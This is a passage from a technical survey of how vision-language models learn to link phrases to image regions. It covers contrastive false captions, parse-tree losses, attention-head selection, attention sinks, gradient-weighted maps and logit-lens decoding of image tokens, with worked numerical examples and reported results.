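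A useful substitute has to fit the sentence but be wrong for the image. The researchers hid one noun in each caption and took the 30 most likely replacements from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Some of these are still true of the image, such as "person" for "man". To filter them out, the researchers calculated the probability BERT assigned each word with the noun hidden and with it visible, then kept the 25 words with the highest ratio of the first probability to the second. For a man reading a newspaper, this kept "menu" and "phone" and rejected "paper" and "magazine".

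| False captions used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, only false pictures | 66.9% |
| Random captions | 66.9% |
| One noun replaced by a plausible word | 74.9% |
| The same, with likely synonyms and broader terms removed | 76.7% |

Accuracy here is the share of phrases for which the centre of the chosen box falls inside the human-drawn one. Using random captions as the false captions added nothing, while carefully substituting words added almost 10 points. Removing substitutes that still describe the image matters because training would otherwise lower the scores of correct matches. Good word vectors helped about as much as good false captions. Without any false captions, accuracy was 66.9% with a pretrained BERT but only 57.4% with one that started from random weights.

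The hand-picked false captions improved grounding more than any other part of the method, but the mutual information argument doesn't cover this gain. Its bound holds for false captions drawn at random, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't hold for their hand-picked ones.

### How a model can match well and locate badly

A model can match a caption to its picture by recognising one thing in it. According to *Align2Ground*, the earlier captioning work of Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2015) matched each word with a region and averaged those scores into one score S for the whole pair. Align2Ground's own version of such a system trains on a ranking loss, which compares the true pair with a false one:

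loss = max(0, m − S(true pair) + S(false pair))

The full loss has one such term for a false caption and another for a false picture. Each term becomes zero once the true pair leads by the margin m, which is 0.1. Suppose the phrases "a person", "sitting" and "a bench" score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 with their own picture, and 0.1 each with a false one. The averages are 0.37 and 0.10, a lead of 0.27, so the loss is zero and training stops, even though the model has located only the person.

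The researchers call this selective amplification, and their results on COCO fit it. The averaging model ranked the right picture first for 48.4% of captions, against 39.3% for a model that compared whole pictures with whole captions, but it located fewer phrases (10.8% against 12.2%). The evidence is not entirely consistent, because after training on the smaller Flickr30k, the averaging model was slightly better at locating phrases too (8.9% against 8.0%).

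Align2Ground avoids this by passing on the contents of the matched regions instead of their scores. A second network combines those contents into the image vector that the caption has to match. This version located 14.7% of phrases and ranked the right picture first 56.6% of the time.

The ablation, which changed one component at a time, shows that passing on contents is not enough by itself. When the model passed on a softmax-weighted average of all regions, it located only 10.2% of phrases. When it passed on only one region per phrase, it located 14.5% by always taking the best-scoring region and 14.7% by choosing at random among the best three. The random choice hardly affected localisation but raised the retrieval figure from 40.3% to 56.6%.

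A model that commits to one region can still choose one that covers only part of the object. A dog's face distinguishes it from a cat better than its flank does, so the face alone can satisfy a contrastive loss. In *Contrastive Learning for Weakly Supervised Phrase Grounding*, the centre of the chosen box was inside the human-drawn box for 76.7% of phrases, but the two boxes overlapped by at least half for only 51.7%. A box around the dog's face would pass the first test and fail the second, but the second test is also harder in general, so the difference doesn't measure this problem exactly.

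The object detector that Wang and colleagues use during training can counter this. For each region, they multiply the detector's probabilities for names such as "dog" by how closely each name matches the main noun of the phrase. This produces a target weight for the region, and they train the model to give regions weights close to these targets. A detector that has learned from boxes around whole dogs should favour the whole dog over its head. The model does not need the detector after training.

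Researchers can also use boxes to decide how long to train. On images held back from training, *Contrastive Learning for Weakly Supervised Phrase Grounding* tracked grounding accuracy and a lower bound on mutual information. The lower bound mostly kept rising, but grounding accuracy peaked and then fell, so the model kept getting better at matching while it got worse at locating. The researchers needed 1,000 images with human-drawn boxes to stop at the peak, because the training loss alone would not have shown them where it was.

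### Constraints from the structure of the sentence

The penalty on overlapping sibling phrases that Xiao and colleagues use is one of two losses they derive from a caption's parse tree. The other concerns a phrase and its parts. The map for "a dog on a leash" should be the union of the maps for "a dog" and "on a leash":

parent-child loss = average of ‖A_parent − max(A_child 1, A_child 2, …)‖²

Here A is a phrase's map, and the maximum is taken separately at every pixel. At each pixel, the penalty on sibling phrases equals:

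sibling loss = −W · log(largest sibling value / sum of sibling values)

W is the average of the sibling values at that pixel. If "a dog" and "on a leash" both have a value of 0.8 there, the loss is 0.55. If the values are 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is 0.05. If both are 0.05, it is 0.03, because W keeps the loss small where both values are low. Without W, training would raise one of the two values even on a patch of sky unrelated to either phrase.

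Blank maps would satisfy both constraints perfectly, because the union of two blank maps is blank and blank maps don't overlap. The constraints can therefore only refine maps produced by another loss, so Xiao and colleagues add a loss that separates matching from mismatched pairs of pictures and phrases. They also froze the text encoder, because training it caused a different collapse in which all phrases got nearly the same vector.

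They measured each constraint's contribution by checking whether the map's highest point fell inside a human-drawn box and how well the map's outline matched human-drawn object masks.

| Training losses | Highest point in the box | Average precision of the outline |
|---|---|---|
| True against false pairs only | 23.0% | 20.3% |
| With the parent-child loss | 23.6% | 21.9% |
| With the sibling loss | 23.1% | 21.1% |
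| With both | 24.4% | 25.1% |

Together the constraints add 1.4 points to the first measure and 4.8 to the second. The larger gain on the second makes sense, since the constraints act on the shape of the whole map and the first measure depends on a single point. But the outline test uses single nouns as queries, and a model trained only on the captions' nouns, with no constraints, already reached 23.8%.

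Parse trees can also impose the wrong constraints. Xiao and colleagues found parsing errors in roughly 20% of images, and even a correct tree can mislead. "The dog beside the bench" refers only to the dog, but the parent-child loss pushes the phrase's map to cover the bench.

### Training on a pretrained model's maps

Large models that match pictures with text already produce rough maps, which can serve as training targets. Shaharabany, Tewel and Wolf (2022), in *What is Where by Looking*, start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images and captions at very large scale. An explanation method computes a map H that marks the parts of a picture that mattered to CLIP's matching score. The researchers describe these maps as unreliable, since they often mark irrelevant regions and miss parts of the object. They train a separate network to produce a better mask M, with values between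 0 and 1, using this loss:

loss = −C(M · I, t) + C((1 − M) · I, t) + 4‖H − M‖² + ‖M‖

I is the picture, t is the text and C is CLIP's matching score. The first term rewards keeping the part of the picture that fits the text, and the second penalises leaving any of that part out. A mask that keeps the entire picture can satisfy both, because the text still fits and nothing is left out. The third term pulls the mask towards CLIP's map, and the last penalises large masks.

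Shaharabany and colleagues tested combinations of these terms on photographs of birds:

| Terms in the loss | Birds located correctly |
|---|---|
| Matching terms only | 42.1% |
| Matching terms and size penalty | 90.0% |
| CLIP's map only | 87.0% |
| CLIP's map and matching terms | 91.1% |
| All of them | 96.5% |

The matching terms were nearly useless until the size penalty blocked the shortcut. Adding CLIP's map to the other terms gained 6.5 points. A network trained on that map alone located 87.0% of the birds, although CLIP's own maps located only 68.0%. Training on many imperfect maps probably averages out errors that vary from picture to picture. Recurring errors would remain, so if CLIP's maps regularly included the water around a duck, the new network would learn to include it too. The test is also easy, with one kind of object and the same text every time, so these results are weak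 evidence about finding the object a phrase describes in a crowded scene.

He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Visual Grounding through Self-Consistent Explanations*, use a model's own maps instead of another model's. They noticed that a model could find an object when it was called a "frisbee" but not when it was called a "disc". The maps for the two words should be identical, and checking this requires no boxes. They had a language model replace the main noun in each phrase with a synonym, then trained ALBEF, an image-text model, to produce matching maps for both versions.

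The first loss is the average squared difference between the two maps, which blank maps would again reduce to zero. The second loss applies only to locations where the two maps add up to at least 0.8. It pushes each map's average over those locations up to at least 0.4 and makes its values more even. For example, a location with 0.7 for "frisbee" and 0.2 for "disc" is included, and training raises the map for "disc", while a location with 0.3 for both is left out. The second loss therefore assumes that the more confident map is right.

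| Training of ALBEF | Accuracy on Flickr30k |
|---|---|
| No further training | 79.4% |
| Its usual losses, original phrases | 78.8% |
| Its usual losses, with paraphrases added | 78.1% |
| Similarity of the maps only | 68.3% |
| Confidence where the maps add up only | 80.9% |
| Both | 81.9% |

Using the paraphrases only as extra training text slightly lowered accuracy, so the improvement must come from linking the two maps. Rewarding similarity alone lowered accuracy by 11 points, as one would expect if the maps were becoming blank or uniform. The two maps can still agree on the wrong region, and if "dog" and "hound" both highlight the leash, the losses used by He and colleagues strengthen the mistake.

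The form of the text mattered too. COCO captions describe whole scenes, and training on them with the usual losses gave 79.9%. Cutting the same captions into short phrases about single objects raised this to 81.2%, and adding the two map losses raised it to 84.1%.

The first row of the table may be the most informative. ALBEF reached 79.4% without any training on its maps, after learning to match captions with pictures and fill in missing words. The specialised losses added between 2.5 and 4.7 points to this existing ability.

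### Grounding as a by-product of predicting the next word

Most VLMs that answer in text learn chiefly by predicting the next word:

loss = −Σ log P(word | image, earlier words)

This formula has no term for regions. But after "A", the word "dog" is hard to predict from text alone, so a model that can retrieve information from the dog's patches will predict it better. After "A dog on the", the word "grass" is easy to guess without looking at the image. GroundeR has the same shortcut, but it is larger here because a long text gives the model much more to guess from.

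*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this objective alone leads a model to link words to what they refer to. Earlier evidence was mostly correlational and came from fully trained models. Wu and colleagues trained small models from random weights, using only next-word prediction, and took measurements throughout training.

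Their simplest experiment uses transcripts of conversations with children, which also describe the scene, instead of pictures. Every word has two unrelated codes, one for scene descriptions and one for speech. To the model, "book" in a scene description and "book" in speech are as different as any two words, so it has to learn the connection from how they occur together.

The researchers then compared how well the model predicts a spoken word when the scene contains the matching object and when it contains a different one:

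gain = average of [ log P(word | matching scene) − log P(word | mismatched scene) ]

If "book" has a probability of 0.20 when the scene mentions a book and 0.02 when it mentions a toy, the gain is log 10, or about 2.3. A model that relied only on the spoken words would have a gain of zero, because those words are the same in both cases. The test covered 100 common nouns, each used in 10 sentence templates and compared with the other 99.

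The gain was positive, and co-occurrence counts could not fully explain it. The connection was concentrated in the middle layers, where certain attention heads carry information from the object in the scene to the position where the model predicts the next word. In one example, the scene describes a child painting a picture of a horse, and the speech is "my favorite animal is the". A single head in layer 7 carried the information from the scene's "horse" that made the spoken "horse" more likely.

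Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in dialogues about real photographs. Their image encoder had learned from images without any text, so the connection between words and images couldn't have come from it. This result is more relevant to VLMs than the one from transcripts, because a scene description already divides the world into separate, named objects, which is much of the work of grounding words in a photograph. The gain is a limited measure, though, because swapping one photograph for another shows that the picture affects the word, but not which part of the picture does.

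Since there is only one training loss here, the informative comparison is between architectures. Grounding appeared in Transformers and in Mamba-2, which processes text in sequence and carries a running memory. It did not appear in LSTMs, an older type of model that also carries a running memory. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LSTMs compressing everything into that memory and being unable to look up an item by its content. Compression can't be the whole reason, because Mamba-2 compresses its input too. The ability to retrieve a particular item seems to matter more, and Transformers do this with attention heads.

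## Reading a word's region from a trained model's attention

If next-word prediction gives a model heads that fetch information from the dog's patches, the weights in those heads should show where the dog is. The model computes these weights every time it runs, so anyone can save them from an open model without further training. The difficulty is choosing which heads to use. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM from 2023 that much of this research uses, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 attention maps for each word, most of which don't show the object.

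### From a list of weights to a marked region

Someone who wants a region for "dog" has to choose which token's attention to read. When the model generates the word, the useful weights are the ones it computes while predicting "dog". The query then comes from the token before it, such as "A", because "dog" isn't in the text yet. When the phrase is part of the prompt, the word's own token may come too early to identify the right dog, because these models process text from left to right. In "the dog beside the bench", the token "dog" can't draw on "beside the bench". The last token of the prompt can draw on the whole phrase, which helps to tell one dog from another, but it gives one map for the whole prompt instead of one per word.

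The methods below differ mostly in how they handle layers and heads. Averaging all of them doesn't require knowing which are good. Selecting a few gives a cleaner map if the selection is right. Weighting them by gradients ties the map to one output.

We then map the weights back onto the image. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 24 rows of 24 patches and takes them in reading order. After dropping the weights on text tokens, we can split the remaining 576 into rows of 24, so the 100th weight belongs to the fourth patch of the fifth row. This works only if each image token still corresponds to one place in the image. Some models merge patches into fewer tokens, which leaves no simple way to map the weights to a grid.

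Some patches get a high weight for every word, so the raw map for "dog" may be brightest on an empty piece of sky. We can subtract the pattern that all the words share or leave out the patches that cause it.

Finally, a cut-off turns the map into a region. Using the map's mean as the cut-off needs no tuning and marks an area, which can be converted to a box. Keeping only the highest point is safer when the map is patchy, but another program then has to find the object's outline. *F-LMM* (Wu et al., 2025) instead keeps the VLM frozen and trains a few convolutional layers to turn attention weights into masks, which reintroduces the need for human annotation.

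### Averaging every head

Cao, Gui and Wang (2024), in *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-Modal Models Without Grounding Supervision*, introduced a method called attend-and-segment. The model describes an image, and for each word it writes, the method averages the weights on the image patches over all heads and layers. It then subtracts the average map of the whole response:

cleaned map for a word = map for that word − average of the maps for all output words

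Here is an invented case with four words and three patches, with weights in thousandths:

| Word being written | Dog patch | Grass patch | Sky patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| "dog" | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| "on" | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| "grass" | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| "dog" minus average | 3 | −1 | 0 |

The raw map for "dog" is brightest on the sky. Subtracting the average map across words makes it brightest on the dog, because the sky's weight is the same for every word. If the sky's weight were 12 for "dog" but still 8 on average, the sky would keep a value of 4 after subtraction and remain brighter than the dog. Subtraction also weakens an object that the whole response is about. If every word had a weight of 5 on the dog patch, subtraction would remove the dog from the map along with the sky. In a one-word answer, there is almost nothing to compare the word's map with.

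For a phrase, a parser finds the central noun, and the method averages the attention maps of that noun's tokens. It then passes the highest point of the averaged map to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate network that outlines the object at a given point. SAM was trained on a very large collection of masks, so the outlines come from supervision, although the link between word and place doesn't.

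Cao and colleagues tested both of the later steps on DiffLMM, their variant of LLaVA-1.5, which adds features from an image generator to the usual image encoder. The task was grounded conversation generation, in which a model describes a picture and supplies a mask for each phrase. The score is mask recall, roughly the share of annotated objects for which the model gives both a fitting mask and a fitting phrase. Subtracting the average map raised recall from 44.1% to 46.6%. Giving SAM the whole map instead of its highest point lowered recall to 36.5%. The researchers attribute this drop to attention tending to fall on only a few spots within an object, which makes the map a poor outline.

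On the test images of the same task, attend-and-segment did better than GLaMM, a model that had learned from masks matched to phrases. A later version of the paper, *Emergent Visual Grounding in Large Multimodal Models Without Grounding Supervision* (2025), reports higher figures for the method:

| Model | Learned from phrase masks | Mask recall, 2024 version | Mask recall, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
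| GLaMM | Yes | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with attend-and-segment | No | 42.7% | 43.5% |
| DiffLMM with attend-and-segment | No | 44.2% | 46.4% |

GLaMM still draws better masks. Its masks overlap the human ones by 65.6% on average, compared with 59.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and 63.3% for DiffLMM in the later version. Since recall also depends on the wording, part of the advantage probably comes from better descriptions.

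A second test evaluates the attention map independently of both SAM and the wording. On photographs from COCO, Cao and colleagues checked whether the map's highest point fell on an object of the right category. It did so 34.0% of the time with LLaVA-1.5 and 40.2% with DiffLMM, compared with 10.5% for a random point. The averaged attention therefore carries information about location, but its highest point still misses more than half the time.

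Averaging doesn't require knowing which heads are good. Cao and colleagues also tested sixteen single heads from DiffLMM, four from each of four layers. Mask recall for these heads averaged 18.4%, and the best reached 34.3%, far below the 46.6% from averaging. An arbitrary head is therefore a bad choice, but these results are little evidence about the best ones. If three of the 1,024 heads were excellent, a random sample of sixteen would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time.

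### Patches that are bright for every word

Real models also have patches like the bright sky patch in the example. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call them visual attention sinks. They found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same irrelevant patches received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Since the word made no difference, they looked for the cause in the patches' vectors.

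Each token's vector in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers. In the sinks, the numbers at positions 1415 and 2533 are enormous. The marker that opens every text, which has no meaning of its own but draws heavy attention in language models, has enormous values at the same positions. So does the language model from which LLaVA-1.5 was built, which suggests that the VLM inherited the effect. Kang and colleagues measure it like this:

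sink value = largest absolute value at the sink positions / √(average of the squares of all the numbers)

For an ordinary number, the ratio would be around 1. A token counts as a sink if its ratio is at least 20, so a single number accounts for at least 400/4,096, or nearly 10%, of the vector's squared length.

The large values appear in layer 2 and last until the final layer. The researchers suggest that an early layer writes them and that later layers preserve them because each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. They do not explain how one patch rather than another becomes a sink.

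A common explanation for sinks is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token has useful content for the current word, and weight on a token that passes on almost nothing does little harm. The measurements in *See What You Are Told* fit this explanation. A patch's contribution to a word is its attention weight multiplied by the content the head passes on from it, and sinks contributed much less than other patches. To use invented numbers, a sink with a weight of 0.30 and content of length 0.1 contributes 0.03, while a dog patch with a weight of 0.05 and content of length 2 contributes 0.10. The sink is six times as bright as the dog patch on the attention map, even though it contributes less than a third as much.

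Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks. LLaVA's performance hardly changed, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches lowered it substantially. But other image patches could still attend to the sinks, so the result shows only that the text tokens don't need to attend to them directly.

A patch's location is a weak clue to whether it is a sink. On the Pascal VOC photographs, 90.5% of sinks lie on the background, but so do 82.9% of all patches. On COCO the figures are 93.7% and 90.5%. Ignoring the background would also miss the sinks that lie on objects. The sink value works better because it doesn't depend on where the patch is or on how long the response is. Using it requires knowing which positions hold the large numbers, and these differ between models. In Qwen2-VL-7B they are 458 and 2570.

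Removing sinks from a map changes only the picture a person sees, but Kang and colleagues also changed the model's attention while it was running. They choose heads that put at least 0.2 of their weight on the image, most of it outside the sinks (the exact cut-off depends on the type of task). In those heads, they take 60% of the weight on all sinks, including the opening marker, and share it among the non-sink image patches in proportion to the weight each already has. Suppose a head puts 0.5 on sinks, 0.2 on the dog, 0.1 on the grass and 0.2 on ordinary text. The method moves 0.3, raising the dog to 0.4 and the grass to 0.2. More of the image's content reaches the text, but that head's map keeps its shape because the dog still has twice the weight of the grass.

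For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised accuracy on POPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present, from 84.8% to 85.9%. On MMVP, which tests visual details that models tend to miss, the score rose from 3.3% to 9.3%. The score on VQAv2, a general question set, rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. The newer Qwen2-VL-7B gained 0.7 points on POPE and 3.5 on MMVP.

When the researchers applied the change to every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero. This suggests that the weight on sinks is not simply wasted. In many heads, it probably keeps the head from adding unwanted content, and moving it onto real patches forces the head to add that content. Blocking the image sinks did not cause this failure, perhaps because the heads could still put their weight on the opening marker.

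### Three heads out of a thousand

In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, the same team (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) selected individual heads instead of averaging. They read the attention maps for the last token of the description and looked for heads whose maps fall on the described object, which they call localisation heads. The selection uses 1,000 described photographs from the RefCOCO dataset, but not its boxes.

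The first filter uses the total attention weight a head puts on the image. Most heads attend mainly to text. The researchers sort the heads by this total, averaged over the photographs, and set the cut-off where the resulting curve bends most sharply, which is at 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The second filter measures how compact the map is. It marks every patch above the map's mean and joins marked patches that touch, including at the corners, into blobs. Each blob's share p is its number of patches divided by the number in all blobs:

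spatial entropy = −Σ p · log p

If all 24 marked patches form one blob, its share is 1 and the entropy is 0, because log 1 = 0. If they form blobs of 12, 6 and 6 patches, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Each blob contributes about 0.35, and the entropy is 1.04 with natural logarithms. The appendix gives the measure's range as 0 to 1, but this formula can exceed 1, and four equal blobs would give 1.39. The mistake doesn't affect the selection, which depends only on the ranking.

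For each photograph, the researchers take the 10 heads with the lowest entropy among those that passed the first filter. They count how often each head is among these 10 across all 1,000 photographs and use the three most frequent heads for every later image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the most frequent is head 24 of layer 14, followed by head 13 of the same layer.

Compactness is a reasonable filter because the patches of one object usually touch. But it doesn't indicate which object they show, and it can't rule out a sink. Suppose a head puts 0.40 on one patch of sky and spreads 0.10 evenly over the other 575. Only the sky patch is above the mean, so the entropy is 0, the best possible score, and the total of 0.50 easily passes the first filter. If the head did this on every photograph, counting over many photographs wouldn't exclude it either.

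In practice the selection works much better than that example suggests, perhaps because heads that depend on sinks usually light up several scattered patches. Kang and colleagues compared the maps with human-drawn masks and found that the heads selected most often also overlapped the masks most. The rank correlation was above 0.7 in every model. They also removed parts of the procedure, using LLaVA-1.5-13B and the validation images of RefCOCO:

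| Filter used | Heads chosen anew for each image | Same three heads for all images |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the image | 23.7% | 23.9% |
| Compactness | 29.8% | 31.3% |
| Both | 67.4% | 87.2% |

In these figures, a box counts as correct if it overlaps the human-drawn one by at least half. Choosing heads separately for each image lowers accuracy by almost 20 points, since the most compact map in a given photograph may well cover the wrong thing.

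To produce a box, the method smooths the three maps slightly, adds them and keeps what is above the mean. It then draws the tightest box around the largest remaining area. The smoothing accounts for only 1.7 points. On the same validation images, the results look like this:

| Model | How it locates the object | Correct boxes |
|---|---|---|
| GroundVLP | Earlier method without training for this task | 65.0% |
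| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | Three heads | 73.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Three heads | 86.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Three heads | 87.2% |
| Shikra-7B | Trained to write box coordinates | 87.0% |
| CogVLM-17B | Trained to write box coordinates | 92.8% |

Three heads from a general model thus match some models trained to produce boxes, though not the best ones. Reading locations from the heads is also far more accurate than asking the model for coordinates. On RefCOCOg, a version of RefCOCO with longer descriptions, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 2.9% of the time when it had to state coordinates in text, compared with 82.3% when locations were read from its heads. The wording of the request may explain part of this gap.

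Human annotation still plays a part. The researchers compared different numbers of heads against human masks, so the masks influenced the choice of three. More importantly, Kang and colleagues say that the LLaVA models may have learned about location from box coordinates during training. Cao and colleagues list Visual Genome, a dataset whose descriptions come with boxes, among LLaVA-1.5's training sources. These results show that a good map exists inside the model without any training of the attention itself, but they are weaker evidence that captions alone produced it.

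Using more heads doesn't always help. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the overlap with human masks rose from 71.7% for one head to 76.1% for three, then fell to 65.7% for five. Yet attend-and-segment works with an average of all 1,024 heads. One likely reason is that it subtracts the pattern common to all words, while the localisation-head method applies its cut-off without this subtraction. Attend-and-segment also needs only the highest point to be right, because SAM supplies the outline. A box drawn around everything above the mean is much more sensitive to errors, since one stray bright area next to the dog can double its width. The two methods also use different tokens and were evaluated on different tests, so the 87.2% is not comparable with the 46.4% for DiffLMM.

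Later work still looks for a small set of heads but changes how to find them. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* describes existing scoring methods by their choice of query token and by how they combine image patches and examples. It finds, using interventions as well as attention maps, that about 1.7% to 2.6% of heads do the locating. Sengar, Saurez and colleagues (2026), in *Few Contrastive Attention Heads Enable Visual Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models*, likewise argue that a few heads are enough, and look for contrastive ones. Contrast could rule out heads that a test of compactness would keep. For instance, a head that always marks the sky would give identical maps for "dog" and "bench" in the same photograph, so comparing the two would exclude it, however compact the maps were.

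### Weighting attention by gradients

Both approaches so far use only the attention weights, but a large weight can have little effect on the output. A gradient adds information about that effect by measuring how much a chosen score, such as the model's score for the word "dog", would change if one weight rose slightly.

Selvaraju and colleagues (2017) introduced the basic idea in *Grad-CAM*, for image classifiers built from convolutional layers. Such a network computes many feature maps. Grad-CAM multiplies each one by the average gradient of the score with respect to it, adds the results and sets negative values to zero. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, adapted gradient weighting to attention. For each layer they compute:

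weighted map = average over heads of max(0, weight × gradient)

Suppose one attention head attends mostly to the dog in an image and a second attends mostly to an attention sink in the sky.

| Patch | Head 1: weight, gradient | Head 2: weight, gradient | Plain average | Gradient-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30, 2.0 | 0.04, 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Sky | 0.10, 0.1 | 0.60, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.035 |

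The plain average is brightest on the sky, but the weighted average is about nine times as bright on the dog. Slightly raising a patch's weight adds a little more of its content to the head's output. If that content is almost empty, as in a sink, the score hardly changes and the gradient is small. The method therefore suppresses sinks without identifying them, and it favours useful heads without a selection step.

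Chefer and colleagues also follow information through several layers. The word "dog" may get its information from the token "brown", which picked it up from the dog's patch in an earlier layer. A map of the later layer alone would show only the link to "brown". Their method keeps a table R of how much each token depends on each input token. It starts with every token depending only on itself, and each layer updates it:

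new R = R + weighted map × R

If "dog" has a weighted link of 0.5 to "brown", and "brown" already has a dependence of 0.4 on the dog's patch, the multiplication adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the dependence of "dog" on that patch.

He and colleagues further trained ALBEF's Grad-CAM maps, while Shaharabany and colleagues started from CLIP maps made with the method of Chefer and colleagues. ALBEF and CLIP each compute a single matching score for a picture and a text, so the gradient of that score covers the whole phrase. A VLM that writes its answer has a separate score for every possible next word, so someone has to choose which score to use for the map. Using the score for "dog" shows what supports "dog", while subtracting the score for "cat" from it shows what favours "dog" over "cat". Grass supports both words about equally, so it should mostly disappear from the second map.

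This takes more computation than reading attention weights, because each chosen word needs a backward pass through the model. The maps also have a weakness that plain attention maps don't, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in one weight with all the others held fixed. In the model, softmax lowers the other weights whenever one rises, and hiding the dog completely is a much larger change. If the leash alone would have been enough for the model to write "dog", removing the dog's patches might not change the answer, even if the map had marked them brightly.

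## Reading words from the image tokens

An attention map shows where a model gets information when it writes "dog", but not what information is there. To find out, researchers look at the image tokens themselves. Each token is a list of thousands of numbers, and the methods below translate that list into words. If the tokens covering the dog translate to "dog" and those covering the lawn to "grass", the translations form a map from words to regions that doesn't depend on choosing the right attention heads.

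### The logit lens

A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each word or piece of a word the model can produce. To predict the next word, the model takes the last token's state (its vector after the final layer) and computes its dot product with each row, as attention does with a query and a key. This gives every word a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

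In 2020, a writer called nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the states of earlier layers, to see which word a text-only model was leaning towards partway through. This is the logit lens, and in a VLM it also works on image tokens. Suppose the state of one patch has only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, and the vocabulary has three words:

| Word | Row of the matrix | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
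| "dog" | (2, 0) | 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3 | 0.67 |
| "grass" | (0, 2) | 0 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.09 |
| "the" | (1, 1) | 1 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2 | 0.24 |

The patch decodes to "dog". Repeating this for every patch labels the whole picture. We can also compare the score of one word, such as "dog", across patches to get a map for that word.

These readings don't depend on the question because, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out, the image tokens come before it and each token can use only what precedes it. In one of the paper's examples, the tokens covering a plate decode to nothing useful in the early layers, but from the middle layers on they decode to "plate", "white" and "round".

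It is surprising that this works, because training checks the model's predictions only where it generates text, and so doesn't directly push an image token towards the row for "dog". One plausible reason is that the model processes image tokens with the same attention heads it uses for text, so image tokens that resemble words are easier to use.

### Which layers yield object words

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) measured how often the logit lens gives the right word. They took 170 COCO photographs with a fairly large object and checked whether the top word at each of the object's patches named the object's category. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the word was correct for 23.7% of the patches in the best layer for each photograph, which was on average layer 25.7 of 33. In the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, it was correct for only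 6.5%, and the best layer was on average 25.1 of 29.

Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph inflates these figures, but counting only the exact category name as correct lowers them. On a patterned sweater, for example, some patches decoded to "cross" and "diam", probably the start of "diamond". Both describe the pattern well, but neither would count.

Later layers aren't always easier to read. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image tokens from layers 26 to 28 decoded to commas and words like "a" and "in". When the researchers removed a component associated with text in general, the same tokens decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". The tokens had contained information about the objects, but a bias towards common words had hidden it.

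### What happens without the object's tokens

Neo and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the tokens at the object's location. They used small objects that covered about 2% to 4% of the picture. To exclude objects that the model could guess from the scene, they kept only photographs where it identified the object normally but failed when noise covered it. They then replaced selected image tokens with an average token before the language model received them, and counted how many correct identifications became wrong. The results for LLaVA-1.5 were:

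| Tokens replaced | Average number | Missing from the description | Wrong on "Is there a …?" | Wrong on an open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| On the object and directly around it | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Ranked highest by a gradient method | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Replacing the object's own tokens left most answers intact. The paper's main finding, a drop of over 70%, requires replacing the neighbouring tokens too, so information about a small object extends beyond its outline. Replacing 40 random tokens had almost no effect, so location matters more than the number of tokens. But random tokens are scattered, and each still has intact neighbours that may hold similar information. A solid block of background tokens would have been a stricter comparison.

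The researchers then blocked attention from the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 lowered performance to 82% of its normal level, but doing so in layers 1 to 10 had no effect. Performance was still 67% when they blocked it in every layer, so information about the object can also reach the answer indirectly, perhaps through the words of the question.

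Layers 15 to 24 come before the layer where object names are easiest to decode, which suggests that the model can use information about an object before the logit lens decodes it as the right word. The evidence is weak, though, because the layer ranges are wide and the two experiments used different photographs.

### Comparing image tokens with words in context

The logit lens uses a matrix that predicts the next word, which may not be the word that describes the patch. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) give an example in *LatentLens* with an image of written text. Where their method reads "couch", the logit lens gives "potato", the word that would come next.

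Their method, LatentLens, compares image tokens with the states of words inside sentences. The researchers ran almost 3 million short descriptions through the language model and saved the states of the words at eight layers. For each image token, they found the saved states that pointed in the most similar direction. A patch of a church tower, for example, might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

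To score the method, they showed GPT-5 the picture with the patch marked, along with the five best-matching words. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one word fitted. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers they examined, 68% of patches were interpretable with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens. A third method, which compares image tokens with the model's input word vectors, reached 32%. The logit lens did much better in late layers, reaching 60% to 80% for some models, which fits the findings of Neo and colleagues.

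The 68% doesn't measure localisation, because the marked area includes the eight surrounding patches and a word also counts if it names a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture. Some patches also pass by chance. About 12% passed near the start of one model's training, when its image tokens should have had little connection to words. GPT-5's judgements matched those of human annotators in 84% of cases, so its errors can't explain the difference between the methods.

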